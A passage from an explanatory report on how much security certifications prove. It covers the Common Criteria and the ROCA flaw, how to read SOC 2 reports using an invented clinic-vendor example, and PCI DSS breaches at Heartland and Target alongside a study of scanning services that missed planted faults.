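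The study then tested whether products certified to stricter requirements had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid. The table shows its main rank correlations, which can range from −1 to +1. A negative value means that stricter requirements were associated with fewer or less severe vulnerabilities.

| Requirement | Number of vulnerabilities | Average severity |
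|---|---|---|
| Assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Configuration management, scope | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Configuration management, capabilities | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Functional specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Flaw remediation | +0.06 | +0.14 |

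Products at higher levels had less severe vulnerabilities on average, but not fewer of them. Janovsky and colleagues overstate the link with severity when they call it strong, since a correlation of −0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in rank. The correlation covers only products with at least one vulnerability, and the published significance figures imply that there were about 180 of them.

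Configuration management, the tracking of every version and component of a product, was as strongly associated with fewer vulnerabilities as vulnerability analysis was. It may be a sign of a well-organized developer. But each level bundles these requirements, so they tend to rise together, and the data cannot show which of them helps. The analysis tested only for negative correlations, so it did not flag that products with stricter flaw remediation procedures had slightly more vulnerabilities. This may be because vendors who handle reports well publish more of them.

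The study also does not compare certified products with similar uncertified ones, so it cannot show that certification made any product safer. The correlations leave out smart cards, because that industry rarely reports flaws to the database. This weakens any conclusion about high assurance levels. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) reports that smart cards account for 72% of active certificates at EAL4 or above.

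The software also counted flaws anywhere in a product, including parts outside the target of evaluation. The researchers defend this choice because users generally expect a certificate to cover the whole product. They mention a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that no attacker could connect a device to its local network.

Researchers also read 25 maintenance reports for products with known vulnerabilities. One vendor appears to have left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual so that customers would keep it switched off. Another took three years to fix three vulnerabilities that had been public before the original certification. Several vendors dismissed vulnerabilities as outside the target of evaluation and gave their reasons in a non-public document. A buyer who finds a maintenance report should therefore check whether the vendor fixed each flaw or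 only explained it away.

### ROCA, a flaw inside the scope

Unlike the faults in the Windows and IBM cases, ROCA, a flaw that researchers disclosed in 2017, lay within what the laboratory had to examine. It was in a library for generating RSA keys, which the chip maker Infineon supplied with its security chips. RSA keys come in pairs, and nobody should be able to work out the private key from the public one. The library's keys followed a pattern that made this feasible, and the pattern was detectable in the public keys. The chips had certificates at high levels, some of which named the library as part of the product, and a buyer who read every document carefully would still have had no warning.

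The flaw spread because certificates build on one another. A laboratory that evaluates a smart card can accept the existing certificate for the chip inside and check only that the card uses the chip properly. In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky and colleagues mapped these references and found that the flawed library was in the chip with the greatest reach, which 77 other certified products referred to directly or through other products. Those 77 certificates could together provide little more than one piece of evidence that the keys were safe. Products that many others relied on also tended to have higher assurance levels.

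Tracing the affected products was difficult. In June 2017, an Austrian e-health provider sent EU governments a memo that named two affected card products but not the maker of the chip. Estonia's identity cards used a different certified chip with the same library. Following every reference from the two named products would have led to more than a hundred certificates, but not to Estonia's. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before elections in which people could use the cards to vote electronically. Janovsky and colleagues could identify the Estonian certificate only by starting from every chip that contained the library. A buyer who depends on a certified product should therefore ask for a list of its components and their versions.

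Old components are a further risk. German and Dutch rules require a new evaluation of the parts of a combined product every 18 months. *Chain of trust* found that about 1% of Dutch certificates and 23% of German ones broke this rule, although some evaluations may have gone unpublished. Janovsky and colleagues also found vendors who responded to a vulnerability by narrowing the certified scope instead of fixing the product.

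### What has changed in current practice

The levels are still in use, and a 2026 edition of the standard keeps all seven, according to iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 15408-5:2026* (2026). But many newer protection profiles, including those the American scheme uses, have no level and instead prescribe the tests a laboratory must run on one type of product. A vendor that claims "exact conformance" must adopt the profile's requirements without changing them or adding its own. This makes certified products easier to compare and prevents vendors from choosing easy claims. However, if the drafters overlook a threat, every laboratory that follows the profile is likely to overlook it too.

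atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024) lists the deadlines for moving to the 2022 version of Common Criteria. Most new evaluations have had to use it since the end of June 2024, and those with exact conformance must do so after 2026. Certificates are normally valid for five years, so buyers will see both versions for some time.

The European Union's scheme, EUCC, has applied since February 2025. It grades certificates as "substantial" or "high" according to how demanding the vulnerability analysis was, so the main grade now depends on how capable an attacker the analysis assumed, not on the amount of documentation. The grade still applies only within the security target. A "high" grade for the network camera under the same assumptions would not cover an attack from the camera's own local network.

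## Reading a SOC 2 report

A SOC 2 report, like a Common Criteria security target, starts from the seller's own description of its system and its controls, which are safeguards and routines such as closing a departing employee's account or testing backups. A CPA firm then gives an opinion on whether those controls meet the AICPA's trust services criteria. The criteria state aims, such as keeping unauthorized people out of the system, and each company chooses how to meet them. Because there is no fixed list of security tests, the auditors of two companies with clean reports may have tested very different things.

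The SOC 2 format dates from 2011. According to the University of Waterloo's *Panel on SOC 2 and SOC 2+ Assurance Services* (2025), customers who outsourced work wanted assurance about the systems involved, but companies were giving them reports designed for controls over financial reporting. SOC 1 reports now cover those financial controls and are no substitute for SOC 2 when the buyer's concern is data security.

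### The parts in reading order

The auditor's opinion usually comes first. The buyer should check that a CPA firm signed it. Linford & Co's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* describes a vendor that wrote its own "SOC 2" and passed it off as real.

The opinion covers up to three points: whether the description meets the AICPA's criteria for descriptions, whether the design of the controls is suitable, and whether the controls operated effectively. Keiter's *What you need to know about the auditor opinion* describes a badly designed control in which staff review a list meant to show everyone with access to a system. The control would fail even if staff did every review on time, because the query that produces the list leaves out vendors.

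An unqualified opinion is a clean one. An auditor qualifies the opinion when part of the system falls short, gives an adverse opinion when the problems are pervasive, and disclaims an opinion when there is too little evidence to form one. Even a clean opinion offers only "reasonable assurance" that the company achieved its own service commitments and system requirements. A vendor that promises to restore service within three days can get a clean opinion on availability and still be unsuitable for a clinic that can't go an hour without access to its appointments.

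In the next part, management asserts that its description is accurate and that the controls worked. This part contains no technical detail, but it makes clear that the company, not the auditor, is responsible for the description.

The system description comes third. SANS, a security training organization, advises anyone who reads only one section to read this one, because it sets the actual scope of the examination. The AICPA does not prescribe a format for it (*Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description*, 2023), and some companies write very little. CBIZ, an accounting and consulting firm, reviewed 193 SOC reports and found descriptions of 7 to 88 pages (*2024 SOC Benchmark Report*, 2024). Only 73 of those were SOC 2 reports, and some of CBIZ's results combine them with the other SOC reports.

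The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system processes data completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy. All 73 SOC 2 reports covered security, and 47 covered confidentiality, which adds two criteria. Only 5 covered privacy, which adds 18, so a buyer mainly worried about how a vendor uses personal data will usually find no opinion on it.

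For a Type I report, the auditor assesses only the description of the system and the design of the controls, as of one date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls operated effectively over a period. In CBIZ's review, most periods were twelve months but some were as short as three, so a buyer can't tell from the "Type II" label alone how long a period the tests covered.

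Type II reports also list the auditor's tests and results. Schellman, an audit firm, describes two kinds of exception: a process whose design could not consistently achieve its purpose, and a process that did not operate as intended. In CBIZ's combined sample, 55% of reports had at least one exception but only 11% had a qualified opinion, so about half of the clean reports contained exceptions. A few reports with eight to ten exceptions, mostly in the same area, still received a clean opinion, and auditors do not have to explain why.

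If a test is described as "inquiry", the auditor asked the company's staff about the control. The Journal of Accountancy warns that rushed examinations may rely on inquiry too heavily. Auditors also cannot test controls that had nothing to act on during the period, such as the response to security incidents when there were none. They used to have to point this out in their report when it affected most of the controls under a criterion. According to CBIZ, they no longer have to, so the buyer has to look through the test results or ask the company.

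Most companies depend on subcontractors, such as cloud hosts. The auditor examines a subcontractor's relevant controls under the inclusive method but leaves them out under the carve-out method. Management chooses the method, according to a comparison published by the US Department of Labor (2022). Of the reports in CBIZ's review that involved subcontractors, 96% used only carve-outs, since a company like Amazon could hardly take part in every customer's audit. A carve-out report's description must still state what the subcontractor does and what types of control the company expects it to have, according to Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*. But the auditor does not test whether the subcontractor has those controls.

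Finally, the buyer should find the list of controls that customers must run themselves, such as removing the accounts of their own former staff. The SOC 2 reports in CBIZ's review listed about nine on average, and one listed 73. The vendor's controls may fail if the customer neglects these, and the auditor does not test whether the customer runs them. *A Control-Driven Framework for Secure SaaS Onboarding in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) recommends reviewing the vendor's security program before the contract and separately reviewing how the customer has configured the product afterwards.

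### A clean report on a different product

Suppose that in late August 2026 a chain of clinics wants to buy Pellworth Insights, a program that finds patterns in patients' appointments. Pellworth is an invented company, but its report is ordinary. The sales team sends a SOC 2 Type II report with an unqualified opinion on security and availability for all of 2025. The system description covers Pellworth Scheduling, an older product, and carves out the cloud host that runs both. The auditor checked the accounts of 25 former employees and found that 2 had kept their access for more than a week, although Pellworth's limit was one day.

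The auditor gave no opinion on Insights. Some of the controls probably apply to it anyway, because Pellworth is likely to screen its staff, manage their laptops and close their accounts the same way for both products. The clinics can ask Pellworth which controls the two products share, but they will be relying on Pellworth's word. The report contains no evidence about controls specific to Insights, such as the rules on who can search its database.

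If the products share a process for closing accounts, its weakness affects all of them. Two late removals in 25 is 8%, but with such a small sample the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 26%. Problems of this kind are common. EY's *13th annual SOC reporting conference highlights* describes a review of more than 2,000 SOC reports in which 40% of the exceptions in SOC 2 reports concerned access to systems. The clinics should ask how Pellworth fixed the problem and whether anybody has checked since.

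To assess the host, the clinics need its own SOC 2 report. They should check that the report covers the services and data centers Insights uses, and compare the controls it lists with those Pellworth expects the host to have. Even a perfect match would not show that Pellworth set up its own part of the cloud securely.

The report also contains no tests from the eight months since December. SecureWorld's *SOC 2 Reports* recommends asking for a "bridge letter", in which the vendor explains such a gap and gives the date of the next report. The letter is the vendor's own statement and adds no testing. If the next report covers 2026 and takes 70 days to issue, the average in CBIZ's review, it will arrive around March 11, 2027. Clinics that must decide sooner could ask for the results of a recent penetration test, in which specialists try to break into Insights.

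The earlier calculation for certificates gives a rough idea of how much the report should count. Suppose the clinics start out giving each product a 60% chance of being adequate, and the report raises this to 83% for Scheduling. Suppose also that Insights has a 70% chance of being adequate if Scheduling is, and a 45% chance if it isn't. The clinics' confidence in Insights should then rise only from 60% to 66%. These figures are invented, and there seems to be no published measurement of how often inadequate companies get clean SOC 2 opinions. But unless the two products are run almost identically, the report should count for much less with Insights than with Scheduling.

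The report still supports the narrower claim that a CPA firm examined how Pellworth ran Scheduling during 2025 and concluded that the controls gave reasonable assurance on security and availability, despite a weakness in closing accounts. It is also some evidence that Pellworth is organized and keeps records of what it does. If the clinics want more than that, they could require in the contract that Pellworth include Insights in the next examination.

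### Common misreadings

Forvis Mazars' *SOC Reports as a Defensible Risk Management Tool* (2026) warns that it is easy to file a SOC report and assume the vendor's controls are in order. Lawyers writing for Mondaq add that managers of American employee benefit plans may not satisfy their legal duty of prudence if they collect a report without evaluating it.

| What the reader believes | Question that exposes the mistake |
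|---|---|
| The vendor is "SOC 2 certified" | Which CPA firm signed the opinion, and is it unqualified? |
| A clean opinion means there were no problems | Which tests had exceptions, and what has the vendor done about them? |
| All the vendor's products are in scope | Where does the system description name the product we are buying? |
| The auditor examined how the vendor uses personal data | Is privacy one of the categories? |
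| The controls worked all year | Is it Type I or Type II, and what dates does it cover? |
| The controls work today | What has changed since the last day of the period? |
| The auditor examined the cloud host | Is the host carved out, and have we read its own report? |
| The vendor has shown that it can handle an incident | Did any incident occur that the auditor could test? |
| Security is the vendor's job | Who on our side runs each of the customer controls? |

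Chio, who runs a vendor-risk company, argues in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026) that a buyer who knows a vendor has a SOC 2 report still knows almost nothing about whether the vendor does what the report claims. That is too strong if the auditor really did the tests, but it is fair for a buyer who only records that a report exists.

### How buyers actually use the reports

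There is little evidence on how customers read SOC 2 reports, and much of it is opinion from firms that sell SOC examinations. CBIZ thinks customers often leave the reports to IT staff, who concentrate on the overall opinion and the exceptions. SOC 1 reports get closer scrutiny because the customers' financial auditors rely on them. The University of Waterloo panel, which included the chair of the AICPA's SOC 2 task force, said academic research is rare and listed how users verify a report's quality as a topic for future work.

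In the largest survey, *SOC for Cybersecurity & SOC 2® for Service Organizations*, Makhija (2024) questioned 106 people who work with or commission these reports. They rated SOC 2's usefulness at 3.9 out of 5 on average, and nobody rated it low, but 46% wanted the reports simplified. Only 15 of the respondents managed vendors, while 22 were auditors, who have an interest in the answer. Makhija also asked for opinions about the reports, not what people did with the last one they received, so some respondents may have rated the reports useful simply because they satisfy a contract.

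*Trust, Because You Can't Verify* (2024) reports interviews with technology buyers at seven colleges and universities. One buyer asked vendors to send their assessment reports "so we can keep those on record". Another preferred the SOC 2 report and a penetration test because vendors' answers to a standard 300-question survey were of limited value. A third said the security team did not have the staff to check every statement from every vendor. Five consulted other institutions before buying, even when the vendor had been through an outside audit. Sometimes nobody asked for a report, because individual departments bought cloud software for $40 a month without telling the purchasing office.

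*The Impact of Persuasive Response Sequence and Consistency* (Sheldon, Bhattacharjee and Barkhi, 2023) reports an experiment on what happens after the auditor finds a problem. The vendor can dispute or concede the finding in the report, and can then take the same or the opposite position when it contacts the customer. The paper predicted that the vendor's choice, and whether it stuck to it, would influence what the customer's managers thought of the service. This is a reason to read the auditor's finding before the vendor's reply. However, neither the experiment nor the surveys and interviews measured how many buyers check the product name, the dates or the carve-outs, so we don't know how common the clinics' situation is.

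### The case for the format

A payroll company and a data center face different risks, and a control that is adequate for one company may be insufficient for another, as KPMG points out. A fixed list of tests would require some companies to run controls they don't need and would miss risks peculiar to others. PwC's *Demystifying SOC 2 reporting* says that one report can also serve many customers. Both firms sell SOC services, but independent research supports PwC's point. *Are Financial Statement Audits Too Coarse?* (Schoenfeld, 2020) notes that Amazon Web Services could not let every customer audit its systems without considerable disruption. Amazon instead pays Ernst & Young to audit them once, and that audit covered 92 controls.

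Schoenfeld, in *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits*, found that about 29% of companies in the S&P 500 index have SOC audits, which are associated with an extra $900,000 a year in audit-related fees. Schoenfeld infers that the audits are worth at least that much to the companies. The companies may value them because customers demand the reports, and that demand is not evidence that the controls prevent breaches.

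Flexibility also makes reports hard to compare. The SOC 2 reports in CBIZ's review had between 34 and 382 controls. CBIZ calls 100 controls a much more rigorous effort than 50, but it also thinks that 50 to 60 are enough to cover security for most clients and that longer lists often come from software checklists. A buyer shouldn't use the number of controls as a score.

The AICPA also offers a broader report, SOC for Cybersecurity, in which management is responsible for every control in its security program, including those that subcontractors perform. Anyone may read it, but it leaves out the auditor's individual tests and results. Makhija's respondents rated demand for it at 1.2 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for SOC 2. Some of them may not have known the newer report well, but the low rating is no evidence that customers prefer broader coverage with less detail.

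That detail is the best argument for SOC 2. Outsiders could not see the laboratory's report on the i3300 payment terminal, but the clinics can read Pellworth's report. Unlike a badge on Pellworth's website, the report shows that it covers a different product, that the host is carved out, when the testing ended and which control failed.

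## Why firms certified to the payment card standard were still breached

The payment card standard, PCI DSS, gives everyone who handles card data the same twelve requirements, which range from firewalls and encryption to staff policies, whereas a company that wants a SOC 2 report chooses its own controls. Because the PCI DSS list is fixed, researchers can deliberately break a requirement and see whether the assessor notices, as three did in 2019. But most of the public argument about the standard has concerned firms that passed and then lost millions of card numbers to thieves.

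### How a firm shows that it complies

The PCI Security Standards Council, which five card brands founded in 2006, writes the standard and approves the assessors. It does not decide who complies. Each card brand runs its own compliance program, and the banks that handle merchants' card payments keep track of which merchants have complied. House Committee on Homeland Security's *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2010) is the transcript of a March 2009 hearing at which Robert Russo, the Council's general manager, described this arrangement. A merchant may face three kinds of check:

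- In a self-assessment questionnaire, the merchant answers multiple-choice questions about its own security.
- In a quarterly scan, an approved scanning vendor uses automated software to probe the merchant's systems over the internet.
- In an on-site audit, a Qualified Security Assessor inspects the merchant's networks, databases and software updates and interviews its staff.

Only merchants with more than 6 million card transactions a year always need the audit, according to *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019). Merchants with 1 to 6 million may need one, and smaller merchants do not. The paper lists the questionnaire as quarterly, but the chairwoman of the 2009 hearing said merchants certify their compliance once a year.

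Most online shops therefore pass by completing a questionnaire and a scan, and the scan can confirm little of what the questionnaire covers. Rahaman and colleagues found that 271 of the 340 questions in the longest merchant questionnaire were about company policies or the capabilities of the merchant's applications, which no outsider can verify automatically. A scanner could check 31 of the other 69, so the bank has to trust the merchant's honesty and competence for more than 90% of the questions.

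### Heartland, certified in April and breached in May

Heartland Payment Systems processed more than 100 million card transactions a month for about 250,000 customers, according to SAP's *We all have lessons to learn from the Heartland data breach* (2009). The assessor Trustwave certified it in 2008. Heartland said this was in April and that it had also passed in each of the previous four years. Dark Reading found the company on Visa's public list of compliant service providers.

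*Three processors breached all claim to have been compliant* (2009) reproduces a statement in which Heartland says that the intrusion into its payment processing system began in May 2008 and that nothing significant had changed in the system since the certification. Because the statement dates only the intrusion into that system, it does not rule out that the attackers were already elsewhere in Heartland's network during the audit.

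Visa and MasterCard, not Heartland, noticed the theft through their fraud monitoring, and Heartland announced the breach on January 20, 2009. Heartland was still on Visa's list that month, some eight months after the intrusion began. By February 11, Visa had marked the entry as under review, according to *Visa puts Heartland on probation over breach but what about RBS WorldPay* (2009).

On March 13, Visa revoked the compliant status of Heartland and RBS WorldPay, another breached processor (The Green Sheet, *RBS, Heartland PCI compliance revoked*, 2009). Heartland could still process payments under strict conditions. It soon passed a new assessment and returned to Visa's list of validated companies on May 4, according to a press release that the blogger Dissent posted (*Heartland Payment Systems Returns to Visa’s List of PCI DSS Validated*, 2009). In January 2010, Visa announced that Heartland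 would pay up to $60 million to the banks that had issued the affected Visa cards (Visa, 2010).

### Target, certified in September and breached in November

John Mulligan, the chief financial officer of the retailer Target, told the Senate that the company's systems "were certified as compliant" in September 2013. Digital Transactions noted that he gave no details of the audit. Target's annual filing said, more precisely, that an independent assessor had found "the portion of our network that handles payment card information" compliant.

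*A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2014) gives the fullest public chronology of the breach. Committee staff compiled it from press reports and expert analyses before Target had finished its forensic examination, so some details are uncertain.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2013 | Target passes its assessment. At about this time, attackers steal the login details of Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor with access to Target's network for billing |
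| November 12 | The attackers enter Target's network |
| November 15–28 | They try out their malware on a small number of cash registers |
| About November 28 | Target's antivirus software detects malicious activity on a server |
| November 30 | The malware is on most registers. The attackers install more malware to send the data out, and Target's intrusion detection system issues urgent alerts |
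| December 2 | Card data starts to leave the network |
| December 12 | The Justice Department tells Target about the breach |
| December 19 | Target announces the theft of about 40 million card numbers |

*Breaking the Target* (2017) dates the break-in to November 15 instead. The thieves also took the names, addresses and other personal details of up to 70 million customers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches* puts Target's reported costs at $248 million.

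The malware copied card data from each register's memory, where the data was briefly unencrypted. Target's security staff did not act on the alerts, and they had not allowed the detection system to delete the malware automatically. The Senate staff also identified requirements of the standard that Target may have neglected, including removing or changing default accounts and monitoring critical system files for changes. The attackers may have used a default account to move through the network.

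Days after the breach, Target hired specialists from Verizon to probe its network. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) obtained their confidential report, which found that nothing would have prevented an intruder inside the network from reaching every cash register in every store.

### How good the evidence of certification is

Hackers put malware on servers at every store of the supermarket chain Hannaford Brothers. A congressional investigation found that Hannaford learned of stolen card numbers on February 27, 2008, and received its certification the next day. The case of Neiman Marcus, a department store chain that lost data on 1.1 million cards, is much less well documented. The company told a senator that its security had exceeded the card standard, according to CIO's *After Target, Neiman Marcus breaches, does PCI compliance mean anything?* (2014).

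| Firm | Certified | Evidence for the certification | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannaford | February 28, 2008 | Congressional investigation | Under way by February 27, 2008 |
| Heartland | April 2008 | Visa's public list, plus Heartland's statements | From May 2008, according to Heartland |
| Target | September 2013 | Target's Senate testimony and annual filing | From November 12 or 15, 2013 |
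| Neiman Marcus | No date given | Its own claim to have exceeded the standard | Made public in January 2014 |

The Neiman Marcus case is weak evidence about certification because the company's letter may describe only what it thought of its own security. Target's statement is also a company's account of itself, but Target made it to the Senate and to investors, who could hold the company responsible if it was false.

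### The claim that no breached firm was compliant

At the 2009 hearing, Russo gave the card industry's standard reply to such cases, testifying that the Council had never found a breached company that was fully compliant at the time of the breach. Joseph Majka, Visa's head of fraud control, said that Visa's reviews had found gaps in the required controls in every case, and that these gaps were major contributors to the breaches. He said the attackers had got in by simple methods that the standard would have addressed.

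Russo compared an assessment to a snapshot, and compliance to a feature film in which every frame has to be right. He also described an insurer's inspector who finds working smoke detectors and full sprinklers in a house. Three months later the house burns down, and the inspector returns to find dead batteries and no water pressure.

The distinction is sound, and SecureState, a security firm, also drew it on its blog in the same month. When Hannaford and Heartland called themselves compliant, they meant that they had completed the assessment, while Visa meant that a firm could show it was meeting every requirement when the thieves got in. Controls also weaken between audits, as staff put off installing security updates or stop following the rules for keeping logs. An audit in September could not have shown that Target's staff would ignore alerts in November.

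But the claim is weak evidence of the standard's quality, because hardly any breach could disprove it. For example, the standard requires firms to protect all public-facing applications against known attacks, so a firm has by definition failed that requirement if a known attack on such an application succeeds.

The length of the standard also makes it easy to find a lapse. Michael Jones, the chief information officer of Michaels, a chain of craft shops, counted more than 220 sub-requirements. If a firm met each of 220 requirements on 99% of days, and the lapses were independent, it would meet all of them on about 11% of days (0.99^220). An investigator who came on a random day would then have about an 89% chance of finding a lapse, even if nobody had ever broken in.

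Some requirements are also ambiguous. Jones wanted to know whether all 40,000 Michaels employees had to acknowledge the company's security policy every year, or only those who handled card payments. He said assessors had answered this differently at different retailers. A firm could satisfy one assessor and then find after a breach that an investigator reads the clause more strictly. Target said in its own filings that it expected investigators to find it noncompliant, even though it had passed in September.

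Visa's claim that the gaps helped the thieves needs more evidence than the claim that gaps existed. Testing it would require the investigators' reports and a comparison with similar firms that had not been breached. If most of those firms had the same gaps, the gaps would explain little about why others were breached. When the chairwoman asked for hard evidence that the standard reduced breaches, Russo replied that the Council kept no statistics on breaches or on who complied. Majka said that nobody knew how many breaches the standard had prevented.

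After Visa suspended Heartland and RBS WorldPay, Dissent linked to a commentary by the journalist Evan Schuman, who asked in its title whether this was "a little revisionist history". Visa had listed Heartland as compliant while thieves were inside Heartland's payment system, so if Heartland was never compliant during that period, Visa's list was wrong for months.

The industry's reply also limits what a certificate is worth. Russo said in written testimony that a firm could fall out of compliance "almost immediately" after a satisfactory report. Suppose a certified firm has a 5% chance each month of letting some control lapse and doesn't repair it before the next audit. The chance that the firm still complies is 74% after six months and 54% after a year. A bank or customer who relies on the certificate usually needs to know whether the firm complies throughout the year.

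### Telling a bad standard from a bad audit or later decay

A breach at a certified firm has three possible explanations, and each calls for a different fix. To tell which one applies, an investigator must find out whether the fault existed on the day of the audit.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The standard was too weak | Every required control was in place and working when the attack succeeded |
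| The audit was poor | The fault already existed on the day of the audit, and the assessor should have found it |
| Controls decayed | Dated records show that the fault appeared after the audit |

The useful records are old copies of system settings, logs of who changed what and when, and the assessor's notes on which machines and documents they examined. A second assessor could also use those records to repeat part of the audit without knowing the first assessor's verdict.

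Hannaford is the hardest case to blame on a decline in security after certification, because the intrusion was already under way when the company received its certification. The assessor may have missed the malware, the required checks may have been unable to detect it, or the assessor may have finished the inspection before the attackers got in, with the certification issued later.

There is evidence of more than one failure at Target. Target ignored the alerts after the audit. Verizon found the open route to the registers in December, only three months after the certification. Large retailers do not usually remove the barriers inside their network that quickly, so the route probably existed in September too. If so, the assessor missed it, thought the standard allowed it, or treated that part of the network as out of scope.

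Heartland said that its system had not changed significantly between April and May. RBS WorldPay also denied any material change that would have affected its certification, according to ITPro's *Visa says RBS Worldpay and Heartland not PCI compliant*. If both were right, the fault probably lay with the audits or the standard. But both companies had an interest in denying such changes, and a system can become less secure without any change to its settings, for example when staff stop reading the logs.

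Critics at the time identified a gap in the standard, which required firms to encrypt card data sent over the internet but not over private networks. According to the chairwoman of the hearing, the Heartland thieves took data as it travelled over such networks between terminals and central computers. Jones testified that Michaels had spent three years asking to send its bank encrypted card data, but the banks would not accept it. Russo answered that many merchants could not afford such encryption and that those who followed the rest of the standard "religiously" did not need it.

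Specialists were still divided after the Target breach. In the CIO article, James Huguelet, a consultant on the card standard, wanted merchants to encrypt card data from the moment a customer swipes the card, which would have prevented the malware from reading it. Avivah Litan of the research firm Gartner said that nothing in the standard would have helped Target detect the intrusion, because typical anti-malware products could not find this malware. John Pescatore of the SANS Institute thought that plenty in the standard would have helped, and blamed assessors who "don't catch much". Later reports that Target's ordinary antivirus software had detected malicious activity count against Litan's view. They do not show that Pescatore was right about the assessors, because Target's staff received the warning and did not act on it.

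Breaches are a poor way to judge the test because investigators look closely only at the firms that were breached. John Sawyer, a security engineer writing in Dark Reading, wondered what would happen if compliant companies were scanned at random times instead of on scheduled dates. Random scans would directly measure how much compliance declines between scheduled scans. Measuring whether a scan can find faults at all requires planting some and checking whether the scan detects them.

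### Thirty-five planted faults

Rahaman and colleagues built an online shop with 35 deliberate violations of the card standard. It used real shop software and had a working cart and checkout, but sent payments to a dummy processor. Six of the violations concerned how the shop stored passwords and card data, such as keeping cards' security codes, and an external scan could not detect them. The other 29 were within the scope of an external scan. Under the scanning rules, 26 of those should each have been enough to deny the shop a certificate.

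The researchers then ordered scans like any other customer. Each scanning service first examined the shop with all its faults. The researchers fixed only what the service required, ordered another scan, and recorded which faults remained once the shop had passed.

Researchers tested six scanning services, four of which the Council had approved. One approved service used another service's scanning system, so there are five sets of results.

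| Scanning service | Price | Faults found, of 29 | Faults left after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Approved | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Two approved services with a shared system | $495 and $2,995 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Not approved | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| Not approved | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

The totals of remaining faults mostly seem to omit the shop's firewall fault. Including it would add one to each approved service's figure.

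All six services certified a shop with serious faults, and the most expensive service left more of them in place than the cheapest approved one. None objected to the shop sending customers' login details over an unencrypted connection. None found either of the two SQL injection faults, which let an attacker enter database commands into a login form. They also missed the cross-site scripting fault, which lets an attacker run code in other customers' browsers.

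Some faults remained because the scanner missed them, and others because the service saw them and let the shop pass anyway. All six services noticed that anyone on the internet could connect to the shop's database. The scanning rules make this an automatic failure, but four of the services passed the shop with the fault unfixed. The service with the weakest approved scan had reported seven of the 18 faults that remained afterward. Stricter enforcement, rather than better software, would have helped with those seven.

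The card scanners missed faults partly because testing from outside has limits. They tested the shop heavily, each sending it between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests. The researchers also ran four general website scanners on the web-page faults the card scanners had missed. One found the unencrypted login and another found one of the two SQL injection faults, but the other two, both commercial products, found none.

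A scanner can also fail a shop unfairly. The best service wrongly reported an SQL injection fault because of the shop's currency menu. The researchers had to rewrite that part of the shop before it could pass.

The paper is inconsistent on two points. Its abstract says that none of the six services fully complied with the scanning rules, but the main text says that five did not. The difference seems to come from what counts as a violation. Five services passed shops in which they had found disqualifying faults. The sixth enforced the rules on every fault it found but missed others that the rules require scanners to look for. The introduction also says that no approved service detected cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker's page makes a customer's browser send the shop a request the customer never intended. However, the detailed results show that the best approved service did detect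 it and required a fix.

The experiment did not cover on-site audits. It tested six scanning services, a small sample given that the Council had approved 97 vendors by April 2019. The researchers chose approved services that looked good and were affordable, so the sample does not show how the average vendor performs. They kept the vendors' names secret because some vendors forbid customers to publish test results, so merchants can't tell from the paper which services to avoid.

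### What a scan certificate is worth

These results can supply the false-pass rate in the earlier formula if we assume that every inadequate shop has exactly one of the 29 faults and that each fault is equally likely. The best service would then pass 24% of inadequate shops (7 of 29), and the weakest approved services would pass 62% (18 of 29). As before, the buyer starts out 60% confident that the shop is adequate, and 95% of adequate shops pass.

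With the best service, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3.9 and raises the belief to 86%. With the weakest approved services, the ratio is 1.5 and the belief rises to only 70%, slightly less than the 73% for a test with a completely unknown false-pass rate. In the earlier contract example, the buyer should sign only if the belief is above 80%, so the decision depends on which approved service did the scan.

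These figures are only illustrative, because real shops do not each have one random fault. The next table shows how the belief changes under other assumptions.

| What is wrong with an inadequate shop | Belief after the best service's pass | Belief after the weakest approved services' pass |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 29 faults a scan could detect | 86% | 70% |
| One of the 26 that should prevent certification | 84% | 70% |
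| One of all 35, including the storage faults | 79% | 68% |
| Two of the 29 | 96% | 79% |
| One of the 8 faults in the shop's own web pages | 66% | 59% |

Shops with several faults are more likely to fail a scan, so a pass is better evidence if faults tend to occur together. The last row matters more if attackers know what scanners miss, because they can look for exactly those faults. Against such attackers, a pass from the weaker services gives a buyer no reason to be more confident.

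### Disqualifying faults in real shops

Rahaman and colleagues also examined 1,203 real websites that took card payments. They could not attack live shops, so they wrote a gentler scanner that checked for 17 of the 29 faults. It found at least one fault on 94% of the sites, at least one that should have prevented certification on 86%, and two or more such faults on 43%. A manual check of the results for 100 of the sites found only one false alarm.

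The researchers did not know which shops had certificates, so the 86% is not a false-pass rate. They assumed that most had passed a scan, since banks require one. But they also suggested that banks may not examine the reports carefully, in which case some of these shops may have operated without a valid pass.

The most common disqualifying fault, found on 63% of the sites, was that the home page loaded code from another website without checking whether anyone had altered it. Only one of the six scanning services had reported this fault in the test shop. More direct dangers were less common: 14% of the sites did not redirect visitors to an encrypted connection, 9% ran outdated remote access software with known weaknesses, and 5% had a database port open to the internet.

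Even so, the survey casts doubt on the 60% starting belief. If "adequate" means free of any disqualifying fault, at most 14% of these shops were adequate, whatever certificates they had. A buyer who starts at 60% must mean something looser, such as a shop that thieves are unlikely to rob.

The false-pass rates are for scanners in 2019, under version 3.2.1 of the standard. The standard has since moved to version 4, so applying the rates to today's scanners would first require repeating the trial.

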